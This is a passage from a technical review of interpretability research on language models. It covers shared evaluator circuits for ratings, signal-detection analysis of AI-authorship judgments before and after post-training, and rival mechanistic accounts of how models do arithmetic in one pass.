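The layout of the attention heads doesn't fit a simple sequence of stages either. For grammar judgments by Gemma-3-12B, the analysis found three heads that both circuits used, nine that only the rating circuit used and five that only the category circuit used. Eight of the nine rating heads are in layers 6 to 26, before the shared heads, which are in the last three of the model's 48 layers. The shared part also includes layers of neurons, some of them much earlier than the shared heads.

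A more direct test tries to move the judgment from a rating prompt to a category prompt. The researchers recorded the shared part's states on a prompt that earned a high rating, and inserted them into a category prompt whose normal answer was negative. If those states carry the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes" (or to "Entailment" when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another). In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed this way in at least 99% of cases on three tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it changed in 97% of cases for sentence similarity, but in about 1% or less for grammar, entailment and reviews. In Llama-3.1-8B, the insertion changed 4% of entailment answers and no review answers.

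Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the formatters. They argue that a formatter with three competing labels, as in the entailment task, spreads the inserted signal too thinly for any label to win, and that formatters in larger models are more selective. They also acknowledge that the shared states may depend on the format, and another of their results supports this. Adding a direction computed from the yes-or-no version of the similarity task to the rating version left the ratings about the same or lowered them in four of the five models. The rating formatter was intact in this test, so a format-neutral signal for "more similar" should have raised the ratings. Directions did transfer between tasks that both used ratings, since one computed from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94.

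The researchers also read the judgment from a single internal direction, without using the model's answer, and compared it with human labels on three tasks. This reading agreed with the labels better than the model's top-choice rating did in 8 of 15 cases. However, an average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, agreed better than the internal direction in 13 of the 15. Most of the judgment therefore seems to reach the answer probabilities, and some of it seems to be lost when the model picks one rating.

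### Does removing the evaluator spare other abilities?

If the shared part is a separate module for judging, removing it should damage judgments but not knowledge. The researchers tested this idea by removing the shared heads and neuron layers from all five models. The ablation of Qwen2.5-7B described earlier was part of this test. For comparison, they also removed three random sets of equal size from the rest of each network. The table shows accuracy on four-option clinical questions, where guessing gives 25%, and on completing simple facts such as "The capital of X is".

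| Model | Clinical: intact | Shared part removed | Random parts removed | Facts: intact | Shared part removed | Random parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% | 45% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% | 63% | 6% | 12% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% | 62% | 54% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% | 59% | 46% | 62% |

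Feldhus and colleagues call a model modular if removing the shared part does no more harm than removing random parts. They classify every model except Gemma-3-12B as modular, but the standard is lenient. On the clinical questions, removing the shared part eliminated more than half of Qwen2.5-7B's advantage over guessing, yet the model still counts as modular because removing random parts eliminated all of it.

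The random sets may also be unusually destructive. The shared part lies mostly in the middle and late layers, but the random sets could include early layers, which supply input to all later ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing two random neuron layers left an average clinical accuracy of 63%, with a standard deviation of 31 points across the three draws, so the damage depended heavily on which layers were drawn. Random sets from the same depth as the shared part would be a fairer comparison.

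The evidence that judgment collapses without the shared part comes from a different operation, in which the researchers replaced the values of the shared connections, one after another, with values from a prompt that deserved the opposite rating. They had selected those connections because they carry the difference between the two prompts, so the rating was bound to change. A better test would remove the same components, and the same random sets, in both the judgment and the knowledge tasks.

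There are also clear exceptions. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the three shared heads cut clinical accuracy from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. Both Gemma models lost more simple facts than under random removal, including Gemma-3-27B, which counts as modular. Qwen2.5-7B lost almost all of its simple facts, but its accuracy at checking factual claims did not fall (81.5% before, 84% after). The circuits the researchers traced for checking such claims used 78% of the shared part in Gemma-3-12B and 64% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The shared part therefore contributes to ratings, but other tasks use it too.

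### Sensitivity and bias

Ratings of similarity or helpfulness have no fully objective right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model judged badly or answered badly. Laubrock therefore chose a judgment with a definite answer, whether a person or an AI wrote a given text, and scored it with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's sensitivity (the ability to tell two classes apart) from its bias (the tendency to prefer one answer whatever the evidence).

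For each text, the study takes the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human" as the model's score. It then calculates the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text has a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Sensitivity is

*d*′ = √2 · *z*(AUC)

where *z* converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. An AUC of .50 gives a *d*′ of 0, .76 gives about 1, and .24 gives about −1.

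Suppose two human texts score −1 and −3, and two AI texts score −2 and −4. The model answers "human" every time, which is bias. It also tends to rank the texts in the wrong order, because the AI text scores higher in only one of the four human-AI pairs. The AUC is .25 and *d*′ is about −0.95. Adding 2.5 to every score would make the model answer "AI" half the time but would not change the ranking or *d*′. A badly placed threshold can therefore explain one-sided answers but not a negative *d*′.

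Pilot tests with commercial models found both faults. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the AI messages in one of the study's text collections, but Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI, and GPT-5.4 at most 7%. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked the messages well, with an AUC between .69 and .90 depending on the prompt, so its main fault was bias. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC between .20 and .34, so they ranked the messages backwards.

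### Authorship is readable inside but misused in the answers

The main study compares six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models judged German texts: short chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. The table compares the median *d*′ of probes with the range of *d*′ for the six models' answers to the same prompt.

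| Texts | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Newspaper | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.42 |
| Textbook | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 | −0.41 |

The probes separated the classes well everywhere, while most of the answers were near or below chance. The comparison is uneven because the probes had been trained on labelled texts of the same kind and the models had not. A simple classifier using only word frequencies did at least as well as the typical probe. A trained classifier can therefore work out the author from the internal states, but this does not mean the model had already formed a judgment that its answer failed to reflect.

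Language models may not have a single representation of "written by an AI" to read out. A probe that Laubrock trained on newspaper segments tended to score human chats as more AI-like than AI chats, with a median *d*′ of about −0.5 across the models tested, because features that mark AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat. A model that applied one fixed rule to every text would do well on some collections and worse than chance on others.

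For the chats, the lens model suggests that several post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. But the students' messages had more adjectives and long words, and the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs. The matching index *G* was −.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −.61 for Qwen3. The models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing as stiff and formal, though the study could not test this.

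Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt helped somewhat, reliably raising *d*′ in 8 of 11 tests on chats and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. The post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons, so a wrong idea of what AI writing looks like explains only part of the problem.

### What post-training changed

On the same prompt, post-training lowered *d*′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. For a model that started at chance, this would reduce the AUC from .50 to about .40. The average *d*′ fell in all six model pairs, though only slightly in two. It also fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model pair and text collection.

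The size of the drop depended on the prompt's wording. Across three versions of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29, and only 8 of the 18 combinations dropped with all three. When the question came before the text, the average drop was similar but no longer statistically significant (*p* = .16). In most cases with checkpoints from each stage, the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. On textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and stayed near zero afterward.

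Post-training also changed how models use background information. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge that believed the stated share would raise its log-odds for "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, when the share rose from 20% to 80%. The base models moved by 6% to 51% of that amount, whereas five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Post-trained models give more extreme probabilities for everything, which explains part of the increase.

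### Stitching two versions of a model together

If two versions of a model started from the same weights, a researcher can join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other and pass the residual stream between them unchanged. This is called model stitching. If post-training had altered only the last step before the answer, the combined model's performance would depend on which version the upper layers came from.

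On the textbook summaries, the difference between the base and fine-tuned versions of Apertus came from early layers. When Laubrock combined the first 8 of the base version's 32 layers with the fine-tuned version's upper layers, *d*′ was 0.59, slightly above the base model's 0.43. With the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned version and the rest from the base model, it was −0.50. The difference also came from early layers in OLMo 2, but on the chats, early layers alone were not enough to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning in either model.

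A *d*′ of −0.50 is well below that of either original model, so combining them has effects of its own. As a control, the study stitched the same versions together and tested the results on factual statements, which both originals judged about equally well. The combined models stayed close to the originals. But those judgments were far from chance, and small disturbances can reorder texts more easily near chance, where their scores are close together. The test shows that early-layer weights can carry the difference into another network, but not that the early layers compute it.

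Activation patching between the two versions narrows down where in the prompt the difference arises. At layer 16, replacing the states at the text changed almost nothing in either model, but replacing the states at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference. In Apertus, for example, this raised the fine-tuned version from −0.04 to 0.41 and lowered the base version from 0.43 to −0.42. This supports the idea that fine-tuning changed how the model uses the text more than how it represents the text, at least by the middle of the network.

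### Negated statements show the opposite change

The German texts can't be shared, so Laubrock repeated the analysis on public statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model, before and after post-training, probes distinguished true statements from false ones with a *d*′ at or near the maximum of 4.54. The answers of two base models scored much lower, at 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, but rose to 3.36 and 4.54 after supervised fine-tuning.

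The base models may have erred because they responded to whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the negation. A truth probe trained on statements without "not" ranked negated statements backwards in both base models, as it would if it detected only whether the city and country match. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements correctly. The study did not check whether the base models' answers matched this signal on individual statements.

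Post-training barely improved answers about simple factual statements, probably because they were already close to what a probe could recover. It also did little for Qwen3 and OLMo 3 on negated statements, which their base versions already judged perfectly. When judging whether hotel reviews were written by guests or by people who had never stayed there, the base models relied on a rule of thumb that positive reviews are genuine. Post-training mostly removed this rule, but the answers hardly became more accurate overall.

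The fine-tuning data may explain the difference. A search for fixed patterns in OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations found 2,685 that matched requests to judge statements true or false, and none that matched requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The search could have missed unusual phrasings, and it can't show which conversations produced the repair.

### Two thousand labelled examples

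To test the role of the training data, Laubrock fine-tuned versions of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. One version got only these conversations. The others also got about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text. Depending on the version, the labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that AI writes the more formal texts. The table gives the *d*′ of each version's answers, averaged over three training runs.

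| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels made the answers far more accurate on news and textbook texts but worse than chance on the chats. Probes at the text positions worked almost equally well before and after training. Practice at answering did not cause the changes in accuracy, because another version, trained on the unrelated task of judging whether a text was about a given topic, did about as well on the three older collections as the version with nothing added.

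If correct news labels had taught the model to use the features that separate AI news from human news, its answers on individual chats should follow a news probe from the base model, even where the probe is wrong. They did, with a rank correlation of .68, compared with .04 after random labels. The answers correlated less strongly with classifiers built on word and letter sequences from the same news texts (.32 and .43). The correlation with the probe remained after controlling for those classifiers, so the model was probably using features it already represented.

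The experiment shows that a small set of labels can determine how a model uses a representation that hardly changes. It does not explain the original drop in sensitivity. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that drop, perhaps because the official version used the full data and updated every weight.

### Processing the input and producing the output

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by studying instructions. They gave models from the Llama-3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families five yes-or-no tasks, including judgments of grammar, stereotypes and world knowledge. They put the instruction before or after the item, or replaced the instruction with four worked examples. Then they trained probes for the correct answer on the tokens of the item (processing) and on the tokens of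 the answer (production).

Changing the layout moved probe accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points either way at the item and 2.2 points at the answer. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the instruction can affect the item's states only when it comes first, and even then it made little difference. Across models, tasks and layouts, probe accuracy at the answer tokens tracked model performance (a rank correlation of .62), while probe accuracy at the item did not (−.15). Some correlation at the answer tokens was likely anyway, since the answer itself appears there.

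Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instruction. When they blocked it only for the item's tokens, the models' accuracy fell by 4 points. When they blocked it for every token after the instruction, accuracy fell by 58 points. The smaller drop is better evidence than the larger one, because a model cut off from the instruction entirely no longer has the question or the request to answer "yes" or "no". The smaller drop shows that a model can read the item without the instruction and still answer nearly as well.

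Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models also showed larger changes at the answer than at the item. In these tasks, tuning increased the information available at the answer. In the authorship study, post-training also had the most effect at the answer, but probes there did worse afterwards on at least one text collection in four of the six model pairs.

### Where the two stages blur

The way OLMo 2 learned to handle negation is the clearest counterexample to the view that a model's representation stays fixed and only its readout changes. Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned model's states into the base model only at the statement. At layer 12, this transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could use the new states correctly, so its main fault had been in how it represented the statement. The transfer was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so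 the effect did not require the model to see the question first.

In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement appeared at the answer instruction and cue after the statement. In Gemma 3 12B, a third of the way through the network, up to 90% of the improvement was at the instruction and question before the statement. Even for authorship, where the text states made no difference at layer 16, they carried roughly a quarter to a half of the change in Apertus's lower layers. Two models can therefore make the same correction at different stages, so studying one would mislead us about the other.

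Waldis and colleagues also found differences between tasks. For grammar, information at the item predicted the model's answers more closely than it did in the other tasks, and only somewhat less closely than information at the answer did. For questions about what a character in a story believes, neither predicted the answers well, and blocking the instruction improved performance.

Part of the difficulty is that all these experiments use prompt positions as a stand-in for stages. The positions after a text read from it at every layer, so readout begins while the text's representation is still forming. By layer 16, the states at the question already contain information gathered from the text in the layers below. Copying these states into another model transfers that information too, whether fine-tuning changed the text's earlier states or only how later positions read them. Laubrock suggests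 swapping the text's states at every layer up to a given depth at once, which would separate the two possibilities, but did not run that test.

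## Whether models do arithmetic by heuristics or by an algorithm

Arithmetic is an easier test case for process accounts than ratings of similarity or helpfulness. A problem such as "226 − 68 =" has one right answer, a program can generate thousands of similar problems, and researchers can write down the candidate procedures in full. A model could look up the answer in a stored table, subtract digit by digit with borrowing, or combine many partial rules, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180".

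The research below concerns answers that a model gives in one pass, without writing out any working. Many models therefore can't use the school method in its usual form. Llama-3-8B, for instance, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it has to produce 158 at once instead of writing 8, then 5, then 1.

Researchers have variously described the computation in that pass as a bag of heuristics, a rotation, a set of digit circuits and a pair of parallel paths. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that researchers still lack a unified understanding.

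### A neuron as a key and a value

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that each neuron in a layer works like an entry in a memory:

layer output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *a*ᵢ = σ(*x* · *k*ᵢ)

Here *x* · *k*ᵢ measures how well the residual stream *x* matches the neuron's key *k*ᵢ. The nonlinear function σ turns this match into the activation *a*ᵢ. The neuron's value *v*ᵢ is a fixed vector, which the neuron scales by *a*ᵢ and adds to the stream. These keys and values are separate from those of attention heads. In the Llama models, each neuron multiplies two matches to get its activation, but its value works in the same way.

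In arithmetic, a key might match a numerical pattern, and the value might raise the scores of certain answers. Suppose three neurons are active on "226 − 68 =". The first adds 0.6 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, the second adds 0.5 to the score of every number ending in 8, and the third adds 0.4 to the score of every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. These figures are invented.

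| Candidate answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 168 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 155 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, so it wins, although none of the neurons singles it out.

### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models do arithmetic by heuristics rather than by an algorithm. They studied four base models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on the four basic operations, using only problems that each model got right. To find the circuit, the parts of the model that do the arithmetic, they patched in states from unrelated problems such as "21 + 17 =" and measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed.

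In the circuit for "226 − 68 =", the first layer of neurons adds numerical features to each number. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. A few attention heads then copy information to the position of the equals sign, including one head for each number and one for the minus sign. From layer 16 onwards, neurons at that position raise the scores of possible answers. A probe can reliably recover the correct answer there, but not at earlier layers or positions.

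The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations, with 0.98 for subtraction and 0.90 for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues measured faithfulness by dividing the correct answer's score by the highest score of any token, so 0.96 is not the share of problems the circuit solved. If the correct answer were 158 and the circuit scored 159 slightly higher, the circuit would be wrong but the ratio would still be close to 1.

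About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that makes about 3,200 neurons for each operation. There are about 45,000 subtractions with numbers up to 300 and no negative result, so the network can't be using a separate neuron for each one.

Many of the 3,200 neurons respond to recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, including this one. Others respond to remainders, to digit patterns such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal numbers. Some neurons directly promote answers that fit the pattern. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often write features for later layers to use.

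Sasaki and colleagues borrowed the phrase "bag of heuristics" for their study of lengths, but they defined their heuristics from the structure of the task before looking inside any model. Nikankin and colleagues instead started with plots of neuron activity, sorted the patterns into types, and wrote a program to match neurons to specific rules.

To test a neuron against the rule "the result is between 150 and 180", the program lists all the problems that fit the rule. It then lists the same number of problems, choosing those where the neuron contributes most to the right answer. If the lists share at least 60% of their problems, the neuron counts as a match. The program matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule.

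The program had many rules to try, which makes the 91% figure less impressive. There are 249 remainder rules alone, covering 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each of the two numbers and the result. The threshold of 0.6 is also much easier to meet for some rules than for others. A neuron with no preference would overlap by about 50% with the rule that the first number is even, since about half of all problems satisfy it, but by only about 9% with the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". Running the same program on a network with random weights would show how many matches to expect from the procedure alone.

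Nikankin and colleagues admit that the rule types reflect what people can recognise. If a network used a pattern that nobody thought to include, researchers might leave the neurons involved unclassified or assign them to the closest familiar rule.

### Switching the heuristics off

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the neurons carry out the rules they were matched to. In one experiment, they switched off all the neurons matched to one rule at a time. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They say the drop was not larger because some neurons fail to fire on problems that fit their rule, and because several unrelated rules contribute to the answer to each problem.

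In the other experiment, they started from a single problem, listed the rules that should apply to it, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. For "226 − 68 =", these could include neurons for an even first number and for results between 150 and 180. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

This comparison supports the labels, because they predicted which neurons would matter for which problems. It is weaker evidence that the neurons form an unordered bag. A neuron whose rule doesn't apply is probably almost inactive, so switching it off would change little no matter how the neurons work together.

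The analysis of wrong answers fits the theory less well. If a model fails when it has too few relevant heuristics, the problems it gets wrong should have fewer matching neurons, but in a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, those problems had more on average. Nikankin and colleagues then added up how much the neurons raised the correct answer's score, and found a slightly higher total for the problems the model got right. They conclude that the heuristics fail by promoting the right answer too weakly. Comparing how much the neurons raise the scores of the right answer and its closest competitor would be more informative, since the difference decides which answer the model gives.

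Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the heuristics had replaced a different method learned earlier in training. They examined snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest at which it did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final heuristics emerged gradually. At each snapshot, the heuristic neurons that were still present at the end of training accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every snapshot, so there was no sign of another method that could do the arithmetic alone.

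The theory also leaves out how a neuron comes to respond to a property of the result. Suppose that a neuron's match is the sum of one contribution from each number, *f*(first) + *g*(second), and that the neuron fires when the sum is positive. Then

match(226, 68) + match(227, 69) = match(226, 69) + match(227, 68)

The two subtractions on the left both give 158. If the neuron fires for both, the left side is positive, so at least one match on the right must be positive too, even though those subtractions give 157 and 159. A simple neuron therefore can't detect "the result is 158", or even "the result ends in 8", directly from the two numbers. Llama's neurons can avoid this limit because they multiply two matches, and in other models an earlier layer can prepare an intermediate result. In both cases, part of the subtraction happens before a neuron that detects results can fire correctly.

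### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how networks represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that each number's state is well described by

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The formula uses nine quantities: one that grows with *a*, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four circles. The fitted matrix *C* places them in the residual stream. A number's position on the circle of *T* is like the position of the hand on a clock with *T* hours. The circle of 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, the circle of 10 shows its last digit, and the circle of 100 shows its overall position between 0 and 99. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, or helix.

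In this format, adding numbers means adding their angles. Take 36 + 59. On the circle of 10, 36 is at six tenths of a turn (216°) and 59 is at nine tenths (324°). The angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus five tenths of a turn (180°), so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100, each step is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm and describe four steps in GPT-J:

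1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for the sum.
4. Neurons in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn the new helix into scores for the answers.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they replaced GPT-J's real state for the first number with the fitted helix. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score 86% as much as patching in the whole state. The figure was 73% for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions and 37% for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

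The helix may not capture everything about numbers, though. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving "*x* − *a* = 0", it did worse than the general-purpose summary.

The weakest part of the evidence concerns the rotation. Building the new helix should involve something like the identity

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. They could describe the input to individual neurons as a mixture of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and these descriptions gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. That fits the Clock algorithm, but finding a helix for the sum doesn't show that rotation produced it. A lookup table could write its answers in the same format. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock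 may be one method among several.

### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, present evidence that models handle the units, tens and hundreds separately, even when a single token holds the whole number. They used three-digit additions and subtractions without carrying or borrowing. For each neuron, they calculated a Fisher score, which is high if the neuron's activation is similar whenever a digit position has the same subtask, such as 7 + 1, and different when the subtask changes. They treated the neurons with high scores for a position as the circuit for that digit.

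They then swapped one circuit's activations between two problems. For instance, the original problem was 347 + 231 = 578 and the source was 261 + 512 = 773. Swapping only the units circuit should change the answer to 573, which has the source's last digit and is wrong for both problems. The table shows how often the swap produced exactly the intended answer.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
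| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These swaps were fairly specific, because probability rarely moved to answers in which the wrong digit had changed, but they were also disruptive. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units circuit in Llama-3-8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The intended answer gained 31, and the six other combinations of the two answers' digits together gained 18. The remaining 30 points went to answers outside these combinations.

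The circuits are also very large. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed for high faithfulness. The results use the Fisher-score threshold that worked best for each circuit, so the effects may look somewhat stronger than they would on new problems.

A digit-by-digit method also needs to carry. To test whether the units circuit does this, Baeumel and colleagues took the circuit from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the circuit also carries the 1, and 572 if it doesn't. Across 200 such swaps, answers without the carry gained the most probability. The digit circuits are therefore only part of the school method, and something else in the network has to handle carrying.

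Some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, write numbers one digit at a time, so the first pass only has to produce the first digit of a three-digit answer. Baeumel and colleagues found no circuit for the units digit in Gemma's first pass.

### Rough size and last digit

Baeumel and colleagues compare their finding with a 2025 finding that, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path estimates the size of a sum while another computes its last digit. The evidence for the two paths comes from attribution graphs, in which features from a transcoder replace the neurons.

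For 36 + 59, the rough path starts from features for numbers near 36 and near 60, and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The precise path starts from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. These lead to a "lookup" feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Some intermediate step of this kind is necessary because, as explained above, a simple neuron can't detect an exact result directly from the two numbers. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

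The two paths make carrying unnecessary. The numbers closest to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The rough estimate doesn't need to be accurate, as long as it is wrong by less than 5. (When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1.)

Interventions largely supported this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the rough path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, which keeps the 9 in the tens place and ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 22%. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are not public.

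### One mechanism or several?

| Account | What it describes | How 36 + 59 becomes 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Single neurons | Many rules raise the scores of some answers, and 95 gets the most |
| Helix | Directions in the residual stream | Angles add up on four circles |
| Digit circuits | Large groups of neurons | Separate groups produce the 9 and the 5, and the carry comes from elsewhere |
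| Two paths | Transcoder features | The sum is near 92 and ends in 5 |

Much of the disagreement disappears if these accounts describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. A neuron for even results is a heuristic, but it also encodes a position on the circle of 2. A number's position on the circles of 2, 5 and 10 depends only on its last digit, so the neurons that write to these circles could belong to a units circuit or to the precise path in Claude. The circle of 100 could provide the approximate size. Baeumel and colleagues inspected neurons with high Fisher scores and found one for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. They similarly suggest that some heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits.

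The best evidence that rules and rotations can coincide comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They used distributed alignment search to find the directions in which Llama-3.1-8B represents a sum, and found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that write to those directions. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

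The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, which respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. For example, one of the two neurons with period 2 responds when the sum is odd. Each neuron's value is also an arrow on a circle, with a length set by its activation. For 18 + 4, the arrows in each group add up to one that points close to 22 on that group's circle. Each group therefore adds the angles, although no single neuron does.

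Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, describes this as a set of small additions done in parallel. For 6 + 8, the result is 0 on the circle of 2, 4 on the circle of 5 and 4 on the circle of 10. Small circles help tell neighbouring numbers apart, because on a large circle those numbers lie close together and noise can easily blur them. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

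Feucht and colleagues also offer a clue about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in this model multiplies two matches. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, where the same neurons do the adding, about 17 of the 28 use one match to read one quantity and the other match to read the other quantity. The identity for adding angles calls for products of this kind. In plain addition, however, both matches respond to both numbers, so the role of the multiplication is less clear. (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, likewise found that symbols, word problems and code share some of the same neurons.)

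So heuristics and algorithms partly overlap. The graded vote on lengths also consisted of separate contributions, and it still gave the same answer as conversion every time. The distinction depends on whether the contributions fit together so that their sum is right across the whole range of problems. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the model's mistakes with the robustness of a true algorithm, but a network that adds angles with some noise would also make mistakes.

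Some differences remain. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to remainders after division by numbers such as 7, 11 and 13, which don't correspond to any one digit or to any of the circles described here. The range from 150 to 180 also depends on more than one digit, unlike the range from 900 to 999, which depends only on the hundreds digit. These neurons may be mislabeled, given the threshold of 0.6, or they may do something that the simpler theories don't explain. Claude also has features for answers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves of this kind don't describe well.

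The accounts also disagree about whether the computation follows a fixed order. In an unordered bag of heuristics, neurons in many layers can promote answers independently. In the Clock algorithm, the network first builds the sum, and later layers use it. The results of Feucht and colleagues favour a definite order, at least for months. Just before the layer 18 neurons, swapping the model's internal representation of the starting month changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after them, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the resulting month worked almost perfectly. The evidence for the circles is incomplete, however, because the researchers had to make the signal ten times its natural size to change the model's answers by moving its position on them.

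The studies also used different models, and nobody has shown that GPT-J, Llama and Claude add in the same way. The experiments on tracking objects showed that even two models with the same architecture can learn different algorithms.

### An experiment to tell them apart

A more selective version of the digit swap could distinguish separate digit circuits from a combination of rough size and last digit. For example, the original problem could be 36 + 55 = 91 and the source 21 + 48 = 69, with only the last-digit information replaced. If the network has a separate circuit for each digit, it should keep the 9 in the tens place and answer 99. If it combines rough size with the last digit, it should answer 89, the number nearest 91 that ends in 9. The helix also predicts 89, because on the circle of 100 the position of 91 is 7.2° from 89 but 28.8° from 99. A loose collection of rules predicts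 a less regular mixture of answers, depending on which ranges have strong neurons.

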